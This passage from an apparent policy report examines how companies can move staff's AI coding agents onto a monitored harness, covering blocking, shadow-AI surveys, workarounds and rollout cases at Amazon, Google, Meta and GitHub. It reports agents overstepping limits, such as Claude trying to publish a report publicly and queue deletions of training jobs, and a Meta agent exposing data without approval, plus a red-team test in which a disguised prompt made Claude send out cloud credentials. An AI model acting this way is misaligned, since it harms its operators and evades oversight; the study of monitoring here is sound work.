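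The company gives up the chance to prevent harm that it can't undo. Auto mode has stopped several actions inside Anthropic that could have caused such harm. In one case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed model-training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. A reviewer reading the transcripts the next morning could have taken the report down, but strangers might already have copied it, and the training jobs would have been lost.

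Some attacks are also hard to find in logs. Anthropic warns that if an agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page, the log may show only a successful call that the agent had permission to make. Anthropic accepts some delay so that it can inspect data from the network before the model reads it.

Whether blocking is worth the inconvenience depends on how many people it drives off the harness and how much of the harm is permanent. Suppose blocking and later review together catch 80% of harmful sessions on the harness, while later review alone catches 60%. Suppose blocking also annoys enough people that the share of harmful sessions on the harness falls from 80% to 50%. The company then catches 40% of all harmful sessions with blocking (0.5 × 0.8) and 48% without it (0.8 × 0.6). But if half the damage can't be repaired by the time a reviewer finds it, review alone prevents only 24% of the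 damage, while blocking could prevent up to 40%.

A company can let the agent edit project files freely, since version control keeps the old copies, and block the few actions that are both dangerous and irreversible. Fixed limits on what the agent can reach block some of these actions without asking anyone for approval. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code an ordinary-looking prompt that told it to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeated runs. A classifier that looks for actions the user didn't want had nothing to flag, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network access and readable files would have stopped this. Most engineers would never notice those limits in a normal day's work.

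Later review also works better if somebody other than the engineer handles the results. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) reports that engineers fix a defect within minutes if they learn of it while coding, but can take days once it has reached the live product. An engineer who hears days later about something her agent did has to reconstruct what she was doing. Facebook's security tool, Zoncolan, sends less certain alarms to an on-call security engineer, who checks them and blocks the change if necessary. It comments directly to the developer only for kinds of alarm that are very rarely wrong. With a similar arrangement for agents, most engineers would hear from a reviewer only when there was a real problem to fix.

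## How many employees use unapproved AI agents, and why

An engineer who is frustrated with the company's agent can use another one, and her employer may never find out. Surveys and device records suggest that unapproved AI use is common, but most of them count all AI tools, so they put only rough limits on how many employees use unapproved agents. The evidence on why people bypass their employer's systems is better, but it comes mainly from older studies of passwords, file transfers and hospital computers.

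Shadow IT is technology that staff use for work without the approval or knowledge of the people responsible for it. Unapproved AI is the newest kind. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a review of 107 studies which concluded that chief information officers vastly underestimate how much shadow IT their companies have.

Unapproved use and unmonitored use are different. A team may have permission to run an agent that nobody records. That agent is ad hoc, but a survey of unapproved use would leave it out. An employee can also break a rule inside the monitored harness, for example by giving the agent a customer file it shouldn't have, and the company would still have a record of it. So a company couldn't work out its coverage from even a perfect survey of unapproved use.

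### Four kinds of use that surveys combine

A question about "AI tools" can cover at least four things. The first is chatbots, which receive the text an employee pastes in, such as a contract, but can't change anything on her laptop. The second is coding assistants, which may only suggest the next few lines of code or may be full agents. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) counts GitHub Copilot and Claude Code in one category. The third is agents such as OpenClaw, which some companies have banned and which can run commands and change files with the employee's own access. The fourth is the use of an approved product through a personal account, where the company can't see it.

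Survey respondents also confuse agents with chatbots. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), more office workers reported using agents (68%) than chatbots (62%). Okta's examples of agents included Microsoft Copilot, which many people know as a chatbot, so some of that 68% have probably never used an agent that acts on its own.

### What the surveys and device records found

The largest survey, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covered people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. It ran between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025), before Anthropic released Claude Code, so the answers are mostly about chatbots.

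Security and software companies paid for the newer figures. Okta sells software for managing accounts and access. Osterman Research surveyed managers and executives for AvePoint's *The State of AI 2026* (2026). Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) gives a figure for agents specifically. Cyberhaven, which sells data security software, took its figures from customers' devices and browsers. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses browser data from LayerX, which Akamai has bought. Quotation marks in the table show published wording.

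| Source | People or devices | Question or measure | Result | Funder or partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Employees who use AI, from a sample of over 32,000 workers | "At your work, how often have you…" followed by "Used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" | 44% at least rarely | KPMG |
| Okta | 492 office workers in seven countries, all recent AI users | Whether they had "ever used an AI tool for work WITHOUT explicit approval" from IT or security | 52% yes, 24% regularly | Okta |
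| AvePoint | 750 managers and executives responsible for data or AI | Whether staff use unapproved tools to create agents | 21.1% didn't know | AvePoint |
| Microsoft | 1,725 data security leaders | Whether employees have "turned to unsanctioned AI agents for work tasks" | 29% of employees | Microsoft |
| Cyberhaven | Staff at 222 companies, 2025 | Share of each product's use that runs through personal accounts | ChatGPT 32.3%, Gemini 24.9%, Claude 58.2%, Perplexity 60.9% | Cyberhaven |
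| Akamai | Staff at companies that use LayerX | Share of AI conversations under a personal identity | 47.1% | Akamai |

Microsoft's 29% comes from people who run data security, not from a sample of employees, so it doesn't measure how many employees use unapproved AI agents. That is true whether they were describing their own habits or guessing at their colleagues'.

An unapproved agent is one kind of unapproved AI tool, so at most 52% of workers in Okta's sample have used one and at most 24% do so regularly, if they answered honestly. All of them had used AI in the previous three months, so the shares among all office workers should be lower. In the Melbourne study, about 58% of employees use AI regularly. If 44% of those regular users have broken an AI policy, that is roughly a quarter of all employees.

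Developers may be well above these averages. Cyberhaven found that the share of developers using a coding assistant rose from about 20% to 49.5% during 2025. The share using two or more doubled, to 32% in November. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's scan of nearly 10,000 developer machines, in which about half the developers had at least one MCP server, a connector that gives an agent extra tools. Some of these connectors were missing from their companies' central inventories. A large minority of developers can therefore switch to a second assistant if the first one frustrates them, but neither source reports how many developers used these tools without permission.

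### Why the figures differ so much

Personal accounts made up about a third of ChatGPT use in Cyberhaven's data but more than 60% of ChatGPT conversations in Akamai's. The two companies have different customers and count different things, and neither has published evidence showing which figure is closer for a typical company.

Both figures are shares of usage, not of people, and some people use AI far more than others. In Akamai's data, the average user had 36 conversations and the top 5% had at least 144. A small group on personal accounts could therefore produce a large share of the conversations, much as 20 engineers ran most of the sessions in the earlier example of a department of 100. Cyberhaven appears to confuse the two measures. It states in its key findings that one-third of employees reach AI tools through personal accounts, but its detailed figures are shares of each product's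 usage.

Akamai found that 14.4% of conversations under company email addresses ran on personal subscriptions. Adding these to the 47.1% brings the share of conversations outside company-managed plans to about 55%.

Small differences in wording also affect the survey results. The Melbourne figure of 44% includes people who had broken a policy only "rarely"; without them it is 31%. It may also include people who broke a policy without using an unapproved tool, for example by putting a confidential file into an approved chatbot. On the other hand, 41% of employees said their organisation had no policy or guidance on generative AI, so they could use unapproved tools without being counted. Okta asked about "explicit approval" from IT, which avoids that problem but can count a worker who uses a tool that her manager suggested and nobody has forbidden.

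News reports can also overstate what surveys found. ITPro's *Shadow AI is creeping its way into software development* reports that more than half of developers admit to using unauthorised AI tools. The survey behind it, by the software company Harness, found that 52% of developers don't use IT-approved tools, but some of them may use no AI coding tool at all.

AvePoint's result measures what managers know about unapproved use rather than staff's actual use. The share of managers who didn't know whether staff use unapproved generative AI rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026, and for tools that create agents it was 21.1%. AvePoint treats this as a loss of visibility, but it could also mean that managers have become more honest about what they can't see, which would be an improvement. In Okta's survey, 90% of executives were confident that they could see which AI tools their staff use.

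All of these vendors sell something that addresses the problem they describe. Okta's first recommendation is to find unapproved agents, and it names its own product for the job. This may affect what a vendor chooses to count, though it is no reason to think anyone invented the numbers. For example, AvePoint reports that 88.4% of organisations had a security breach due to agents in the past year, but its list of breaches includes poor logging that hindered an investigation, which most readers would call a weakness rather than a breach.

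Self-reporting, by contrast, probably makes the figures too low. The Melbourne survey was anonymous, but its researchers still expect people to have under-reported conduct that makes them look bad. 47% admitted to using AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate, while 63% had seen or heard of others doing so. People have less reason to be embarrassed about what others do, but several respondents may have been describing the same colleague.

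### What device and network records miss

Device records don't depend on anyone's honesty, but the personal-account figures above cover only part of AI use. Cyberhaven uses a browser extension to identify accounts, and its figures are for sites such as chatgpt.com and claude.ai, where people mostly chat. They don't include agents run in a terminal, and the extension doesn't cover personal laptops or phones.

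A company's network records have gaps beyond encrypted traffic and home networks. Canale and Soulis explain that a connection often runs through servers the AI provider shares with unrelated services, and that the network doesn't show which program opened it. A model that runs entirely on the laptop leaves no trace in these records. An inventory of installed software can also miss agents, since a home-made one can be a script of a few dozen lines that nobody installed.

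Rules that look for agents by behaviour alone can mistake ordinary developer software for an agent, because plenty of it also stays connected to an outside service and runs commands. Canale and Soulis tested this on a Windows computer with 12 agents they had built, some harmless workloads, and "behavioural twins", copies of the same programs that connected to a service with no AI in it. Two detection rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin. Their own program, Agent Detector, also checks which service a program connects to and what configuration files it has left. It flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs.

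However, Agent Detector scans only once an hour, and only about one scan in three detected an agent that worked intermittently. If scans are independent, eight in a working day would catch such an agent 96% of the time (1 − (2/3)⁸). An agent that runs only once, for ten minutes between two scans, will usually escape. The program also misses agents inside the Linux system that many developers run within Windows, and the test used only one workstation. A company that ran a similar program would still learn more about agents than it could from any of the surveys, though it would have to check separately who had permission.

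### Why employees go around approved systems

When Okta asked workers why they used unapproved tools, the most common reasons were that their own account was easier (80%) and that their team already used the tool and considered it normal (78%). Slow or difficult approval came next (57%), followed by approved tools that didn't meet their needs (49%). These answers are useful because they concern AI, but people aren't always good at explaining their own habits, and it's easy to agree with a reason that a survey supplies.

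Two studies looked more closely at how people get round computer rules at work. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews of about 50 minutes each at one large multinational. Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and followed clinicians as they worked. Neither study is about AI. The multinational's staff volunteered for the interviews, and the researchers counted how many raised each problem without being asked about it directly. The counts below therefore show which problems came up often in the interviews, but not how common they are at other companies.

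**Missing tools.** Security measures had blocked the main task of 53 of the 118 interviewees, and 43 had used workarounds outside the rules. One had people send him documents under a false file type to get them through the company's filter. Another carried two company laptops because neither let him do his whole job.

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, one of whom got remarkable benefits from generative AI. Three whose employers had banned it used it anyway on personal laptops. A better default removes this cause of unapproved use only if the default agent can do the work. In Okta's sample, 52% of workers had used unapproved tools, and 49% of that group, or about a quarter of all the workers, said the approved tools fell short. Preinstalling those same tools would still leave that quarter with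 a reason to use unapproved ones.

**Slow approval.** Slow IT support had led 38 of the interviewees to find their own solutions, and 13 described staff using colleagues' accounts while they waited for access. One described a newcomer who got access after about four months, when he was about to leave. Putting an agent on every laptop by default addresses this cause better than the others, because nobody has to apply for it. It also addresses the most common reason Okta found, as long as signing in to the company's agent is as easy as signing in to a personal account. But access has to change when people's jobs do. Koppel and colleagues point out that trainee doctors change departments every 30 days, so permissions that were right last month may be wrong today. Similarly, an engineer who changes teams has to wait for access again if the agent can't open the new team's code.

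**Unclear rules.** More than half of the interviewees (62) felt that the company communicated poorly about security, and 57 had got their ideas about security from their manager or colleagues. The three managers in the study had received no security training. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of employees had used an AI tool without knowing whether they were allowed to. Only 6% of the unapproved users Okta surveyed said the reason was not knowing that they needed approval, but people may know that a rule exists without knowing what it permits.

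Preinstalling an agent makes it obvious which agent the company wants staff to use, but not which files they may give it. Their team's habits may also lead them away from it. Koppel and colleagues found that hospital staff often taught workarounds to newcomers as correct practice. Similarly, a new engineer could find the monitored agent on her laptop and then hear from a colleague that nobody uses it.

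More rules may not help much. The Melbourne researchers found that misuse, such as uploading company information to public AI tools, was most common where employees reported a ban (67%), less common where a policy guided AI use (56%), and least common where there was no policy (33%). They suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. Companies may also have written the rules because their staff were already uploading company information.

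**Pressure to produce leads some employees to use unapproved agents.** Almost half of the employees in the Melbourne survey (48%) worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI, and those under more strain at work tended to use it more carelessly. Harish Peri, an Okta executive, told CIO Dive that staff try new tools and agents to meet deadlines. Managers often go along with it. Kirlappos and colleagues concluded that line managers were complicit in workarounds because they, like their staff, valued productivity more than the security rules. One of the blind and low-vision professionals, who sometimes has other employees reporting to them, had chosen to ignore colleagues' AI use and expected to keep doing so. Making a monitored harness the default won't remove deadlines. Someone in a hurry will pick whichever agent finishes soonest, so deadlines can push staff toward a monitored harness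 if it is fast and away from it if it is slow.

**Some employees may want privacy.** The evidence for this is thinner, and none of the reasons Okta published mentions it. Canale and Soulis cite the Melbourne finding that 61% of employees had avoided revealing their AI use, but employees can hide AI use from a boss without objecting to a log. One of the blind and low-vision professionals deliberately kept a project description vague, fearing that more detail would bring restrictions. Hospital nurses keep a single sheet of paper, which they call the "brain", listing all their tasks for the day and sometimes remarks they don't want in the formal record. A better default agent can't remove this cause and may make it worse, because the default agent is the one that records employees.

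### Learning from unapproved agents before they do damage

Kirlappos and colleagues argue that companies should learn from workarounds instead of trying to eliminate them. All 118 of their interviewees understood that the information they handled mattered, and 108 took active steps to protect it, so carelessness is a poor explanation for their workarounds, which showed where the rules didn't fit the work. The company lacked this information partly because it didn't ask for it. Eight interviewees felt that concerns they had raised went unnoticed, and the researchers warn that a lack of complaints doesn't show that the rules work.

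An unapproved agent can be informative in the same way. If three teams have separately connected an agent to the same database, the monitored harness should probably have that connection. Canale and Soulis describe a study that followed 27 shadow IT systems after their discovery. The companies phased out some, replaced others, and kept the rest, managed by either the IT department or the business unit that had built them. A company could likewise move a useful agent behind its gateway.

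The objection is that a company can only learn from an agent it has found, and the agent may do harm first. Microsoft warns that agents can inherit permissions and work at scale where security teams can't see them. An agent with an engineer's access can delete a database in its first session, whereas an unapproved spreadsheet may hold bad figures for months before anyone acts on them. Workarounds can be dangerous even when staff mean well. Koppel and colleagues describe a doctor who couldn't find a drug in the hospital's ordering system and typed the order into a free-text box. Nobody saw the order, and the patient lost half his stomach.

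Agents can also leave behind scripts, automations and connectors. Canale and Soulis argue that these are unapproved too, and that some are agents that can create more. In their model, the total grows exponentially if these leftovers multiply faster than the company removes them. For example, if a company starts with 100, and they produce 10% more each month while it removes 5%, it will have about 180 after a year. If it removes 15%, it will have about 54. Canale and Soulis make clear that the model is not a measurement, and most scripts presumably never produce another. Even without exponential growth, though, a company that waits a year to look for leftovers will have more to remove.

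The objection seems right for agents with access to sensitive systems, where the harm from one bad session may outweigh anything the company could learn from it. But a company can find out what its staff are missing before it discovers an unapproved agent. It can check which requests for tools it refused or left waiting, and ask the engineers who have stopped opening the monitored harness. When Agent Detector finds an agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge instead of blocking the agent. A company could add a question to that notice about what the approved agent couldn't do.

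## What happened when companies banned, required or replaced tools

Between November 2025 and May 2026, Amazon went from steering its engineers away from outside coding agents to supplying two of them. Its engineers complained openly about what the approved agent lacked. This is the best-documented case of a large company trying to choose its staff's agent. As with most of the cases here, the details come from leaked memos and unnamed employees, and monitoring wasn't the reported reason for the policy. GitHub has published both the rules and the results of a requirement it placed on developers, but that requirement was about how they sign in.

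### Amazon's attempt to move engineers to Kiro

In October 2025, after assessing OpenAI's Codex for about six months, Amazon marked it "Do Not Use" in its internal guidance. It briefly gave Claude Code the same label, then withdrew it after a reporter asked. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* reports that in November two senior vice presidents told staff that Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool, was "our recommended AI-native development tool". Amazon would keep supporting the outside tools already in use but didn't plan to add more.

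Amazon's rules were stricter for production work. Business Insider's *Amazon limits on Claude Code frustrate employees* (February 2026) reports that employees needed formal approval to use Claude Code for that work or on live products. Amazon maintained that it had no explicit ban, but Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter on the software industry, calls it one. The difference is slight for an engineer who works only on live products, because all of that engineer's use of Claude Code would need approval.

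About 1,500 employees backed a call on an internal forum for Amazon to formally adopt Claude Code, Business Insider reported. Engineers argued that the limits disrupted their work and slowed development, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (2026). Staff who helped sell Bedrock, the Amazon service that gives customers access to other companies' models, also complained, since Claude Code was one of the products they promoted. One of them expected customers to ask why they should trust a tool Amazon hadn't approved for its own use.

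Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code* (2026) points out that Kiro already ran on Anthropic's Claude models, so the engineers were largely asking for a different harness around models they already had. Their request was reasonable, because LangChain's score changed a lot when it replaced only the harness. A company therefore can't assume that its staff will be content with its harness just because a good model runs inside it.

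In May 2026, Amazon vice president Jim Haughwout announced that staff could use Claude Code, and that Codex would follow a week later. Both would run on Bedrock. Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool* describes this as Amazon giving in to its employees. Their pressure probably mattered, but Amazon also had commercial reasons to change its mind. It had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and signed a $38 billion cloud deal with OpenAI, and its spokesperson linked the decision to both tools now running on Amazon's cloud.

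The original policy also had a commercial motive. The two executives asked engineers for feedback to improve Kiro, and Orosz gives that as the reason for the restrictions. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how engineers react to monitoring, but better evidence that many will object when their employer limits them to an agent they consider worse. Nobody has reported how many used Claude Code without approval in the meantime.

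### What Amazon's figures measure

Amazon said that roughly 70% of its software engineers had used Kiro at least once in January 2026. In May, its spokesperson put the figure at 83% and said that teams were still "primarily using" Kiro, but did not define what counted as use. The increase may reflect more engineers using Kiro, a different definition, or both.

Neither figure measures the share of agent sessions that ran in Kiro. Suppose 100 engineers each run 400 sessions a month. If 70 of them run one session in Kiro and the rest in another agent, 70% of the engineers have used Kiro, but fewer than 0.2% of the sessions ran in it. If those 70 use only Kiro, 70% of the sessions ran in it. To measure its coverage, a company has to count sessions, including those in other agents.

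The move to Bedrock also doesn't show that anyone reviewed sessions for misconduct. Depending on how people sign in, a company may not even be able to tell who ran a session. According to *Claude Code deployment patterns and best practices with Amazon Bedrock* (2025), a guide for Amazon's customers, the records don't identify users who sign in with an API key, while a direct connection to the company's identity provider gives complete attribution. Amazon hasn't disclosed which method its own engineers use, or whether anyone reads their prompts and tool calls.

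Companies can also go months without examining how their AI tools are used. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* that a failed Claude project at Amazon cost $1.8 million and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. Excess spending is usually easier to spot than misconduct in a transcript.

### Google, Microsoft and Goldman Sachs

Google barred most employees from using Claude Code and Codex because of security concerns, but they could request an exception by showing a business case. An exception is recorded permission to work outside the standard system for a stated purpose and time. The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a Bloomberg report from April, reports that some Google DeepMind teams used Claude Code, including people working on the Gemini model itself. Its sources, former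 employees, didn't say whether each team had gone through the exceptions process.

Any exceptions covered some of the most sensitive work in the company. Engineers who tried to use Google's approved tools also often hit capacity limits, and a ban is harder to follow when the permitted tool is sometimes unavailable.

*Google Lets Engineers Use Claude for Coding as Gemini Remains the Default* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Google expanded engineers' access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in September. Engineers use the model through Antigravity, Google's own development platform, and have a quota. Amazon, by contrast, had allowed outside harnesses and run them on its own cloud. Google's approach is simpler to monitor because Claude and Gemini sessions both run in its own harness, where it can design the records. However, it won't satisfy engineers who want Claude Code itself, as many at Amazon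 do.

Microsoft moved in the opposite direction from Amazon. The Verge reported that it has begun cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences and moving engineers to GitHub Copilot CLI. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem*, links the change to the cost of AI. Microsoft owns GitHub, so the change also moves staff onto an in-house product. It may meet less resistance than Amazon's did, since some Microsoft engineers had already started moving to Copilot CLI after a workshop. After a company cancels its licences for a tool, engineers with personal subscriptions can keep using it unless something on their laptops or the network blocks it.

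In July 2026, Goldman Sachs's technology chief praised the tools that traders had built with coding agents. State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026) reports that by early November, new internal guidance reserved those agents for engineers. A trader whose tool breaks now needs an engineer to repair it, and if none is free, she has a strong reason to use an agent of her own. A company that withdraws agents from a department could reduce that temptation by assigning an engineer to each tool the department relies on.

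### The OpenClaw bans

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their email, files and other accounts. It quickly became popular in January 2026, before most companies had a policy on it. In February *Wired* reported that a Meta executive, whom it did not name, had told his team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. This doesn't establish that Meta banned it across the company.

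*Wired* also described bans at smaller firms. Jason Grad, chief executive of the start-up Massive, told his 20 or so employees to keep the agent off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts, and he did so before any of them had installed it. At Valere, a software company, an employee mentioned OpenClaw in a chat channel for new technology, and the president replied that it was strictly banned. About a week later, Valere's chief executive let the research team run it on an old computer and gave them 60 days to work out whether the company could use it safely.

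Of these three orders, only the one at Meta is known to have carried a penalty. None of the companies has published device records or any other count of how many people complied. Gizmodo mentions that OpenClaw deleted the entire inbox of a safety leader at Meta, but this doesn't show that anyone broke the executive's rule, which covered one team's work laptops.

The main advantage of these bans was speed. A chief executive can message 20 people in a minute, whereas a proper security review takes weeks. An agent with access to an engineer's accounts could do serious damage in that time. Valere's ban seems the best of the three because it gave curious employees a permitted way to try the agent and set a date for a decision. Threatening dismissal may deter more people, but it gives anyone who has already installed the agent a reason to hide it, especially if it has deleted something.

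Banning one product doesn't remove the kind of risk it poses. In another incident at Meta, an engineer used an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent acted without approval, which exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorised employees. Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* cites an incident report, so Meta was at least able to investigate. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident and said no user data was mishandled.

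Meta has also restricted approved outside agents, for a reason specific to companies that train models. The Information reported in June 2026 that Meta had set strict limits on how its applied AI engineers could use Claude Code and Codex. One memo told teams to pause some tasks because the agents' output might end up in Meta's training data, which could cause "serious escalations with partner companies". To check that staff are following a rule like this, a company needs to know which agent produced which piece of work, so it would have a use for session records even if it weren't looking for misconduct.

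### When companies require staff to use AI

Some companies that restrict agents also press staff to use AI. Mann and Holmes report in *Meta Officially Ties Employee Performance to AI Usage* that Meta has formally tied employees' performance to their use of AI. A former Google employee told Bloomberg that Google counts AI use in performance reviews. An engineer under both kinds of rule has to show that she uses AI a lot, but may be barred from using the agent she works best with. If the approved agent has also reached its capacity limit, the two rules together push her towards an ad hoc agent, although work she does with it may not count in her review.

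Rewarding use can also make the company's figures misleading. Suppose staff run 1,000 useful sessions a month, 600 of them on the monitored harness. They then add 1,000 pointless but harmless sessions on the harness to improve their performance reviews. Coverage rises from 60% to 80%, but the company catches no more harmful sessions than before, and its reviewers have far more transcripts to read.

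Amazon has moved away from this approach. In October 2026 its engineering leaders revised the guidelines for software engineers to stress results over the choice of tools (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon also told engineers that using more AI doesn't necessarily mean doing better work. A company with a monitored harness could similarly, and reasonably, let staff choose whether to use an agent, but require that any agent they use for sensitive work be one whose sessions the company records.

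### GitHub's two-factor requirement

An attacker who takes over one developer's GitHub account can sometimes add malicious code to software that thousands of people install. In May 2022 GitHub announced that it would require people who contribute code to use two-factor authentication, which asks for a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone app. It began enforcing the rule in March 2023.

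GitHub introduced mandatory two-factor authentication one group at a time. It chose accounts by what their owners could do, such as publishing an app for others, releasing a new version of a program or administering an important project. According to GitHub's *About mandatory two-factor authentication*, each selected developer received an email, saw banners on the site and had 45 days to set up the second factor. After a further seven-day grace period, developers who hadn't set it up couldn't use GitHub.com until they did.

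GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who were required to enable two-factor authentication in 2023 did so. Adoption among all active contributors, many of whom were not yet subject to the rule, rose by 54%. This increase is relative, so a starting rate of 40%, for example, would have risen to about 62%.

GitHub's support requests about two-factor authentication fell by a third, although 54% more people were using it. If the two figures cover the same period and similar users, requests per user fell by more than half (0.67 ÷ 1.54 = 0.43). GitHub attributes the fall to the research and design work it did before the launch. It also automated more of account recovery, which more than halved the number of recovery requests that needed much staff attention. Twenty-eight days after people set up their second factor, GitHub asked them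 to check that it still worked. It reports that this helped 25% of users fix a mistake or replace something they had lost before they were locked out.

GitHub had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these developers would have signed up without a deadline. But 95% uptake in such a large group is hard to explain without the threat of losing access. The fall in support requests is also good evidence that a mandate doesn't have to overwhelm support staff.

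Companies shouldn't expect an agent harness to reach GitHub's 95%. A developer sets up two-factor authentication once, in a few minutes, and GitHub asks for the second factor only at sign-in and for sensitive actions, whereas a harness affects her work all day. GitHub could also see exactly who had complied, and it locked everyone else out of something they needed. A company can see who has opened its harness, but not who is also using another agent at home. Finally, GitHub exempted accounts that companies manage for their staff, so its results come mostly from people who were not acting under an employer's instructions.

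A company can't block an employee's access to every AI model. It could get closer to GitHub's position by keeping the credentials for its sensitive systems on the monitored harness, so that employees who want their agents to reach those systems have to use the harness.

Many automated programs act on a developer's behalf using a token, a stored credential that needs no password. GitHub let existing tokens keep working even when their owners were locked out, because critical automation depended on them. An agent rollout shouldn't copy this exception, because every script with an old key would go on calling models as before.

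### A block that developers can override

GitHub has a gentler control to keep passwords and access keys out of code. Developers sometimes leave these secrets in by accident, and anyone who can read the code can then use them. GitHub's "push protection" scans new code for secrets when a developer tries to upload it, and stops the upload if it finds one. The developer can remove the secret and try again, or upload it anyway by marking it as a false alarm, a test case or something real that she will fix later.

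If her reason is that she will fix it later, GitHub opens an alert that she and the project's administrator can both see. If she gives either of the other two reasons, GitHub records an alert that is already closed. GitHub launched the feature with 69 patterns that it could recognise accurately, to avoid interrupting developers needlessly. GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations* describes a later addition that lets companies see how many secrets the feature blocked, how many developers overrode it and which reasons they gave most often.

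A similar option would suit many of the checks in a monitored harness. An engineer whose agent can't run a harmless command could give a reason and continue, and the session would still be recorded. Without that option, she might finish the job in another agent. Like clicks on Google's "Not useful" button, the recorded reasons would also show the team that runs the harness which checks to fix or switch off.

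However, a person in a hurry can pick whichever reason causes the least trouble. For example, a developer can close an alert about a real password by marking the password as a test case. GitHub doesn't report how often people do this, so it isn't known how honest the recorded reasons are. A company could check a random sample of them. It should also make sure that a person gives the reason, since a block doesn't stop an agent that can click through it. For actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a customer database, requiring a second person's approval would be safer.

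### A rollout plan

A company that wants to move its staff onto a monitored harness could adapt GitHub's schedule. The last column of this table gives the basis for each step, but no controlled test supports any of the steps.

| Time | What the company does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before any announcement | Tries the harness with volunteers, fixes what annoys them, and lists the scripts and overnight jobs that the change would break | GitHub credits early research for its fall in support requests. The list of jobs is a judgement |
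| Day 0 | Notifies the first group, made up of staff whose agents can reach the most sensitive systems | GitHub chose groups by what their accounts could do |
| Days 0 to 45 | Sends reminders inside the tools people already use and staffs a help channel | GitHub's notice period. Nobody has compared it with a shorter one |
| Days 45 to 52 | Allows one week's grace | GitHub's schedule |
| Day 52 | Stops agents outside the harness from using those systems, apart from recorded exceptions | Loss of access worked for sign-in but is untested for agents |
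| 28 days after each person's set-up | Checks that the harness works for her and that its records are arriving | GitHub's check caught many faulty set-ups |
| After the first group has settled | Repeats the process with the next group | GitHub proceeded in stages. Waiting for problems to settle is a judgement |

Starting with the staff who have the most access can bring most of the benefit early. Suppose they make up 20% of staff but account for 60% of harmful sessions, weighted by damage. If the company moves 90% of their sessions onto the harness, it can review the sessions behind 54% of the harm. Moving the same share of sessions for a random 20% of staff would cover only 18%. But the staff with the most access probably have the most unusual requirements, and a clumsy launch would disrupt the company's most important work, so the trial with volunteers should include a few of them.

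The company should also have the harness ready before it announces a deadline. Amazon limited outside tools while asking engineers to help improve Kiro, so the engineers faced the restriction before they had the better tool. GitHub did its design work first. Two cases from different settings can't prove that the order matters, but the evidence on friction also suggests that people will look for other tools if the permitted agent wastes their time.

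**Exceptions need an end date.** If a company grants ten a month and never withdraws any, it will have 120 after a year, and by then some of the people who asked for them will have changed jobs. If each lasts 60 days, about 20 will be in force at any time. The record of each exception should name the agent, the work it is for, the data it may use, the person responsible and the place where its sessions are stored. A company can exempt someone from using the harness and still record the agent's sessions. Google's business-case rule and Valere's 60-day trial are precedents for parts of this, but neither company has published how many exceptions it granted or what happened when they expired.

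When a team repeatedly renews an exception, the harness usually lacks something the team needs. If a research team has renewed three times because it needs to give models a new kind of tool, the company should add that ability to the harness or add monitoring to the team's own harness. Otherwise the exception becomes permanent, and the reviewers never see that team's work.

**New tools need a quick decision.** Amazon spent roughly six months assessing Codex before rejecting it, then reversed the decision about seven months later. Agents change so often that a six-month review may cover a version nobody uses any more. Slow or difficult approval is also one of the more common reasons office workers give for using unapproved AI. A company could let staff try any new agent within a day or so on an isolated machine without company credentials, and promise a provisional decision on wider use within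 ten working days.

Keeping that promise would take about one full-time reviewer if the company received ten requests a month and each took two days of work. The reviewer shouldn't be responsible for the success of the company's own agent. Someone in charge of a product like Kiro has an interest in turning down a rival that engineers like better, and engineers who suspect this will be less likely to make requests.

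Employees who miss the deadline should lose access to the sensitive systems until they comply. GitHub's rule worked this way, and the penalty doesn't depend on catching anybody. The company can then reserve discipline for people who deliberately evade the controls. An engineer who forgot about an old script could report it without putting her job at risk.

The company can also use the stages to find out whether the plan works. If it randomly chooses which of several similar teams go first, it can compare them with the teams still waiting. It can measure, in both groups, the share of agent sessions that run on the harness, the number of ad hoc agents on company laptops and how long ordinary tasks take. If ad hoc agents become more common in the teams that have moved, the company should find out why before it sends the next group its 45 days' notice.

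## How monitoring agents also monitors employees

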